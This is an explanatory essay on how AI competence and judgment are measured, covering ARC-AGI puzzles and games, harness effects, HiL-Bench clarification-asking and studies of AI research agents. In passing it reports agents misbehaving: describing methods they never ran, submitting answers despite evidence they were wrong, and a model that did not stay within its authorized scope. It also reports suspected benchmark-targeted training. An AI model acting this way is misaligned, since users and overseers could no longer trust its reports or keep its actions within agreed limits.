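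The comparison most relevant to judgment is between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended tasks, such as giving advice. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains carried over mostly from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved a model's mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training with an automatic checker that marked answers right or wrong brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the model practiced on. Larger gains required a reward model, and they grew as the practice requests became more open-ended.

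The pattern held for two families of models. It suggests that learning to solve well-defined problems doesn't teach a model to infer what people want when the goal is vague. Developers can train models to do that too, but they need data about people's preferences. All of these experiments used small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion weights, and frontier models may transfer skills better.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

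If a single broad competence lies behind a model's results, models that do well on one test should do well on most others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people and proposed that a general factor, g, explained it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in language models by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If it captured 100 percent, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct all its scores. In people, such a factor typically captures 40 to 60 percent.

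In language models, a single factor usually captures more of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and found that one factor captured 90 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten tests, and reports that one factor captured 75 percent. At first sight, these results match what the third view predicts.

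But two unrelated traits can be correlated because both increase with a third. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because older children have bigger feet and read better. Newer language models are better at nearly everything because developers keep spending more on data and computing. Krakauer removed the part of each score that the model's release date could explain. The general factor still captured 77 percent of the remaining variation, so the trend over time explains only part of the correlation between scores.

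Model size matters more in a much larger sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, though for some pairs it was as low as 0.11. Controlling for the number of weights lowered the average to 0.48. A standard statistical check suggested five or six separate factors rather than one.

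Controlling for size can also be misleading. The third view holds that more training produces broader competence, so removing the effect of size removes some of the evidence for that view. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, but some of it may reflect differences in how much text the models learned from. These can be large even between models of the same size, so the number of weights is a poor measure of total training effort.

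The tests also have a lot in common. Most consist of short written questions with one correct answer, so a model can improve on all of them by getting better at following instructions and taking exams. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong general factor it found partly as a defect of the tests, many of which measure the same thing. Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac found a factor that captured 66 percent of the variation. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence because they saw little evidence that it included solving unfamiliar problems.

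Data contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data, could produce the same pattern. A developer who collects more of the web will tend to pick up more questions from every public test, so the scores will rise together even without a common ability. Kearns notes that changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or just rephrasing a question, can shift scores drastically. Controlling for date or size would not remove the problem of contamination.

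### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer thinks language models are becoming more specialized. On a set of four tests, the first factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024. He connects this with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved most on hard mathematics and science.

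The later group contains just four models, as he acknowledges, so this is very weak evidence. By then, the best models were also close to the maximum score on some of the tests. When nearly every model gets about 95 percent, the small differences are mostly noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also reports that after he removes the general factor from the five tests, the average correlation between them is −0.24. He reads the negative correlations as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But the arithmetic alone would produce a similar figure, because all five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, and if they vary equally across tests, their average correlation must be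 about −0.25.

The grouping of the tests is more informative. Hard mathematics and science still go together after the subtraction, as do simple arithmetic and programming.

Even a strong and stable general factor would not prove that models have one unified competence. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small skills can produce the same pattern of correlated scores. Suppose each test draws on ten independent skills of equal importance, and any two tests have five of them in common. Every pair of tests will then have a correlation of 0.5, although no general ability exists. A large enough set of small skills will cover most familiar work, but only a model that can work out something new would succeed at a task that requires a skill outside the set.

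## How current systems handle unfamiliar problems

To find out whether a model can go beyond a stock of learned skills, researchers need problems that its training has not covered. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the best-known tests of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

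intelligence = average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Suppose two players start from nothing and become equally good at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A match between them would be even, but by this measure the first player is far more intelligent.

### Puzzles on colored grids

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 colored cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, the change might be to fill every closed outline with red but leave outlines with a gap as they are. The solver needs only basic ideas, such as "object" and "inside". Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

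Language models improved very slowly at first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then did much better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet cofounded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models without such reasoning still do poorly. This is evidence against the simplest form of the third view, that predicting more text is enough. It isn't evidence against the version that includes further training, because the successful systems are language models that received it.

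ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that no leading model had scored above 5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Some of this gain may come from training aimed at the test. ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. A private puzzle may then closely resemble several that the model has already solved. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colors. The model's reasoning still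 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had clearly learned from ARC material, although this doesn't show how much the material helped.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't define winning. The player has to find out what each action does, what the objects are and what ends a level. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

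The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game new. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the AI system needed a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 100 percent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25 percent. Later levels also count for more. Suppose a system completes the first three of five levels, with the same number of actions as the median person on level 1, twice as many on level 2 and four times as many on level 3. Its score for the game is

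(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 11%

A low score is therefore compatible with completing quite a few levels. Thinking between moves is free.

ARC Prize tests frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, on 55 private games. The table gives the best scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
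| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra's figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the news site EconoTimes still reported it as the model's result in the standard setup in late October 2026. Small systems built for the games score much lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) describes one that scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where each entry gets one processor, nine hours and no internet access.

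Targeted training could also explain part of the jump in July. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, but that nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model. Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides an independent check. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. But in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though two games are too few to settle it.

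### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same private games in a different harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories (compaction). The amount of reasoning Astra was set to do made a big difference in the standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter.

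| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness.

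OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when its harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the earliest moves once the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI's products use both settings, and the company trains its models to work with retained reasoning.

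The intelligence can also come from the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one that contains their own ideas about how to play. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation has published a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, a software project, reports 99.95 percent for Opus 5 in its own harness, but such a figure means little without independent testing on unseen games.

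According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. This distinction is roughly right. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about the games, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The 99.9 percent score is therefore good evidence that Astra, with an ordinary memory, can work out unfamiliar games of this kind.

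The result in the standard harness also matters, because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed there. In that harness, the model must judge which of its conclusions will be relevant later. Astra performs much less reliably this way than with its memory intact, though it might improve if OpenAI trained it to work from notes alone. Its weights don't change in either harness, so what it learns within a game doesn't count as continual learning.

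### Few moves, but a great deal of training

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It now finds that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

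Astra has surpassed people when experience is measured by these actions alone, but Chollet's formula also counts what a system knew before. Margondai, Rader and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Any practice on similar games would also have to count. People also start with advantages from evolution and from years of handling objects and playing games, and nobody knows how to put these on the same scale as training data.

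In its notes, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. In another harness, where it could write and run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. These are explicit models that a system can consult and update, which Marcus considers the missing part of language models. Astra, a language model, built them during use, although the notes alone don't prove that its success depended on them.

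The games still present only a restricted kind of novelty. They are deterministic, and each has a fixed way to win, so the player has to discover a goal but never has to weigh one goal against another. They also exclude most knowledge of the world by design, so they can't test whether a system can combine medical and financial knowledge, for example. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI and that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

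To explain recent progress, the foundation argued in March 2026 that reasoning models can automate a field if their earlier training covers it and success can be checked exactly. A game with a definite win allows such a check, so even Astra's result doesn't show how well AI systems would do in fields without one.

Cost matters too, though less than these limits. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Because people failed many games, each human solution cost around $35 on the easier public games. The model is about ten times as expensive, though AI prices, unlike wages, tend to fall.

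### Strong and weak abilities in the same model

Solving new puzzles is only one part of a system's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and makes each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
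| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores predate Astra, whose reasoning and visual scores would probably be higher. Both models scored zero on memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a film.

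A person who could not form new memories would lose only 10 points from the total but could not hold most jobs. Equal weights make sense for describing how broad a system's abilities are, but not for predicting whether it can do a particular kind of work.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to predict this more directly. They point out that a coach can predict that a high jumper will fail at three meters from knowing that she can jump two, but not from knowing that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts. They divide the abilities needed at work into 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, control of attention, understanding of space and communication. A language model rates how much of each capability every test question demands, from 0 to 5. The researchers estimate an AI system's capability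 by finding the level of demand at which it starts to fail.

They profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work requires. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that current models share many weaknesses and that switching suppliers may not remove them. The workplace activities required a fairly similar core of capabilities. The employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it their work demands, so the scores can identify promising uses for a trial but can't show that a system is capable enough for the work.

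Prunty and colleagues also argue that being able to predict a system's failures matters more than high average accuracy. Suppose one system processes 95 percent of insurance forms correctly and makes its errors at random. Another gets 90 percent right and fails on the 10 percent that are handwritten. An office using the second system can send handwritten forms to a person and trust the system with the rest. If it uses the first, someone has to check every form, or the office has to accept that one in twenty will be wrong.

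Stronger models don't necessarily perform more evenly across problems. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their counts varied more from question to question. Because the number of ideas had no upper limit, some of this extra variation would be expected from the higher average alone. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier.

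### Why users meet more gaps than the average suggests

Joshua Gans, one of the economists who described judgment as working out payoffs, has built a simple model of this problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, begins with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 meters in turn. The average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

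0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI system knows the right answers at randomly placed points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it makes the best possible guess from the answers on either side. The right answer changes irregularly along the line, so the guess is least reliable in the middle of a gap. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is

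d(X − d) / X

which averages X/6 over the gap. The average gap has length 1/λ, so one might expect an average error of 1/(6λ). But more tasks fall into long gaps than into short ones. The gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ, so users experience an average error of 1/(3λ), twice as large.

Gans sets the value of using the system for a task at 1 − error/q and the value of not using it at zero, where q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. With λ = 1 and q = 0.25, a buyer who goes by the average gap expects a gain of 1 − (1/6)/0.25 ≈ 0.33 per task. A user who relies on the system for everything actually gets 1 − (1/3)/0.25 ≈ −0.33 and would be better off without it. But if she knew the expected error for each task and used the system only when that error was below q, she would gain about 0.26 per task.

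If the developer doubles the number of known points, even the user who can't see the gaps gains about 0.33 per task, but the gap she experiences is still twice the average. Gans concludes that larger models make fewer errors without becoming less jagged in relative terms, which could explain why surprising failures continue while test scores rise.

This conclusion assumes that more training adds known points at random. Developers can also look for gaps and fill them, which Gans treats as a separate kind of investment. The basic model also assumes that a system can only guess from nearby answers, whereas Astra seems to work out the rules of a new game by experimenting. The doubled error is a warning about tests that give too little weight to sparsely covered kinds of tasks. A test that draws tasks in the proportions users face would give the right average, but it wouldn't show users where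 the gaps are.

### People have gaps too

The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game means that at least some people can solve each one, not that everyone can. The ARC Prize Foundation tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it if at least two completed it. In the results listed in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 42 percent of attempts (145 of 342) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one of the public games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

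Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 percent, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. OpenAI estimates from the recorded games that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public set. If that is right, Astra beats the average tester even in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7 percent on the harder games. A critic writing as momom2 objects that the scoring guarantees high human scores, because the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. This is a fair criticism of the slogan "100 percent solvable by humans", but less fair as a criticism of the comparison between models.

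Results on ARC-AGI-2 are similar. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts, well below Opus 5's 90.4 percent. But the human figures may be too low. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting. The ARC-AGI-3 sessions used the same payment and also limited the time for each game.

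Unevenness alone therefore can't disqualify a system from general competence, since it would disqualify most people too. But people's gaps are easier to work around. Prunty and colleagues note that employers can assume that nearly every adult has certain basic abilities, so they only need to check for specialist skills. They can't assume the same of an AI system, which may answer a hard question brilliantly and still get an easy one wrong.

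A system that performs well on average but fails in ways nobody can predict is competent enough to be useful where mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. Where mistakes can do serious harm, it also has to recognize when a problem is beyond its ability, as a good doctor does when she refers a patient to a specialist. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this, because a player gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know what to do.

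## How AI agents judge in open-ended work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tests whether AI agents given a vague request can decide what to work out themselves and what to ask about, as a human programmer has to. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and seeing the results. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, took 300 tasks that good models can usually solve and removed or obscured information that the agent needs. Half of the tasks involve changing real software, and half involve writing database queries.

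Each task has three to five gaps. Of these gaps, 42 percent are missing details, such as the time limit in a motor racing question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The rest are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague is a separate language model that has a list of the gaps and the information that fills them. If the agent asks about one of the gaps, the colleague provides that information. Otherwise, it replies only "irrelevant question".

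An agent can rarely solve these tasks by guessing, because the researchers kept a task only if their reference models almost never solved it without the colleague and at least one model usually solved it with all the information. Many gaps appear only during the work, so an agent can't find them all by reading the request carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it could only read the request and ask questions.

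### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but then its user might as well do the work herself. The benchmark therefore combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent, so

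Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / (0.08 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

An ordinary average of the two would be 44 percent. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80 percent. If it had asked one good question and guessed at the other gaps, it would have scored 33 percent.

The benchmark also measures how often the agent solves the task in at least one of three attempts. The table gives the results for three of the models in the original test.

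| Model and type of task | Solved with all information | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
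| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. The database tasks have four gaps on average. If an agent had an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36 percent chance of doing so at least once, which is close to Claude's 39.3 percent. Claude therefore noticed most of what was missing in the databases, but that isn't enough in work where one wrong assumption spoils the result.

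The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, asked one question per database task on average, although each task had about four gaps to find. In one task, GPT-5.4's instructions stated that the database had no "economic_resilience" column, but the model wrote a query using that column anyway. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad.

Claude sometimes recognized a problem and did nothing about it, so recognizing what it doesn't know and acting on that are separate skills, at least in this model. An automated judge examined 20 database runs in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In eight of them, Claude submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked.

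All the models resolved fewer gaps in software than Claude and Gemini did in databases. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know a lot about normal programming practice, so they can always find a plausible default. A model that knew less might have asked about the gaps instead of filling them with defaults.

HiL-Bench has no human baseline, and experienced programmers would surely miss some of the gaps too. The simulated colleague is also less helpful than most real ones, because it rejects broad questions and answers only one point when a question covers two. Every gap in the benchmark matters and has exactly one right answer. Office workers also have to decide which gaps are too small to ask about, and HiL-Bench tests this only indirectly, by penalizing irrelevant questions.

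### Can models learn to ask?

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 120 tasks of one type. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the share of the gaps that it had found. In a task with four gaps, an agent that found them all and wasted two questions would earn

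4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 1 = 2 points

while an agent that never asked would earn nothing.

On 30 tasks kept out of training, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, although its reward did not depend on solving them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks asked better questions in database tasks, though these gains were smaller.

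The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer is encouraging, but this conclusion goes further than the evidence. People created the gaps in both types of task by the same procedure, every task had at least three gaps, and the same simulated colleague answered the questions. A model could improve at both just by learning that something is always missing and that asking helps. The evidence would be more convincing if it included tasks in which nothing is missing and tests in a field like law or medicine.

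Instructions alone can also make a big difference. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial coding tools had closed the gap. At first they hadn't, partly because some of these tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. The researchers then told the agents that they must ask questions and would fail the task if they didn't. With this instruction, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 53 percent of tasks, up from 7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose from 3 percent to only 15 percent with its best instructions. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code than to the instruction to ask.

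GPT-5.5 could therefore find many of the gaps but usually didn't look for them or didn't ask. This suggests that some failures of judgment reflect habits from training, which rewards finishing a task alone, rather than a lack of ability. But telling the agent that it must ask also tells it that something is missing, and noticing this is a large part of what the benchmark is supposed to test.

Judging by the published scores, newer models do much better without such special treatment. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving 28 percent of all tasks. By late October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80 percent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 67 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent, presumably on the same measure. Most of the gain probably comes from models getting better at asking questions, since a lack of programming skill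 did not hold the earlier models back, though better programming may account for some of it.

These scores call for caution because two thirds of the tasks are public, and the paper describes a reward that any developer could use to train for the benchmark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises that the models ask for clarification when needed and check with the user before doing anything important, so Meta evidently worked on this behavior. Meta also has close ties to Scale AI. It bought a large stake in the company in 2025, and Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang now oversees Meta's model development as chief AI officer, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Astra, a competitor's model, also scored more than twice the best score from June.

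An agent also has to recognize what it isn't allowed to do. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay, in internal tests, within its authorized scope.

### Research without a fixed target

In research, unlike in HiL-Bench, often nobody knows exactly what is missing, and the researcher has to decide which ideas to try, what would count as an answer and when to give up. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks favor tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, so their scores can overstate or understate what AI systems can do in practice.

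Scale Labs reports that the best agent solves 99.4 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of programming tasks with automatic checks. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, is 21.25 percent. This low score doesn't measure judgment alone, because a freelance project can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly drawn picture or a corrupted file.

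Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to separate the two with what they call a shadow evaluation. They take a good unpublished research paper and give an agent its question, but not its methods or findings. The agent writes its own paper, and the original authors grade it as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

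The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. One was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, additional credits for experiments, and free access to the internet. It could delegate work to copies of itself and have several AI tools review its drafts.

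The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also didn't cheat. When an exciting claim failed a test, they dropped it and reported the negative result.

But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried a few ways of detecting distribution shift from the model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work.

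Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems in the records of the runs.

- The agents misjudged what a publishable answer requires. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they rejected these ideas after tests on small, handpicked or artificial data sets, then presented the failures as findings.
- They backtracked badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
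- They responded to criticism without imagination. When a review said that an experiment was unsound, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
- They had little sense of their resources. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, although it could see the balance and had instructions encouraging it to use the rest.
- They drifted away from their instructions, including simple ones. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

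The agents showed their judgment most clearly in how they handled feedback. They received the relevant criticism but lacked a sense of which points mattered. In fifteen rounds of review, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all about equally. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

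Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of training a better researcher by rewarding papers that the AI reviewer accepts. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The low scores are weaker evidence than the records of the work, which show specific mistakes that a careful supervisor would notice at once. Only two papers were graded, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most papers by people, and there was no human comparison. A capable researcher who was new to the question and had only six days might have been rejected too, though she would probably have used the time she had.

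When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it made nearly all the same mistakes. A defect in the first harness is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But both models have since been overtaken, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity could shift quickly, according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

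### The same failures in other sciences

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found similar problems. It turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what puzzled them, but leaves out the method and the result. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

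Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Some are invisible in the final report, for example when an agent describes a method it never ran. The researchers trace most of the patterns to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that the agents don't reliably check their claims against what they found, revise the claims that fail, and ask whether their whole approach was sound.

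The researchers had an AI judge label all 800 runs. The judge could open the files and run the code. They compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge reached 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript. Agreement varied by pattern, and the researchers are less confident in the labels for depth of thought and adaptability, which are closest to judgment.

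They also conclude that the models cause the problem, not the harnesses. Their design can't establish this, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six of the eight ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a separate harness. The repeated experiment by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't separate the two causes either, because it changed the model and the harness together. A study that looks for failures will also find them in human research, but it can show which kinds are common. The common kinds here match those in the two shadow evaluations.

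### Choosing which experiment to run

Scientists often speak of taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which the evaluation organization METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. The paper tests whether agents have the taste they would need for this, using much newer models than the studies of complete research projects did.

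Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers about language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Before any experiment ran, the model had to do three things:

1. State a result that would count as success, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points.
2. Give the probability of that result.
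3. Rank its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

Other agents then tried to carry out all the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones. This improves on earlier studies, which mostly evaluated ideas without carrying them out. Kanke cites one in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than those from human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once people carried the ideas out.

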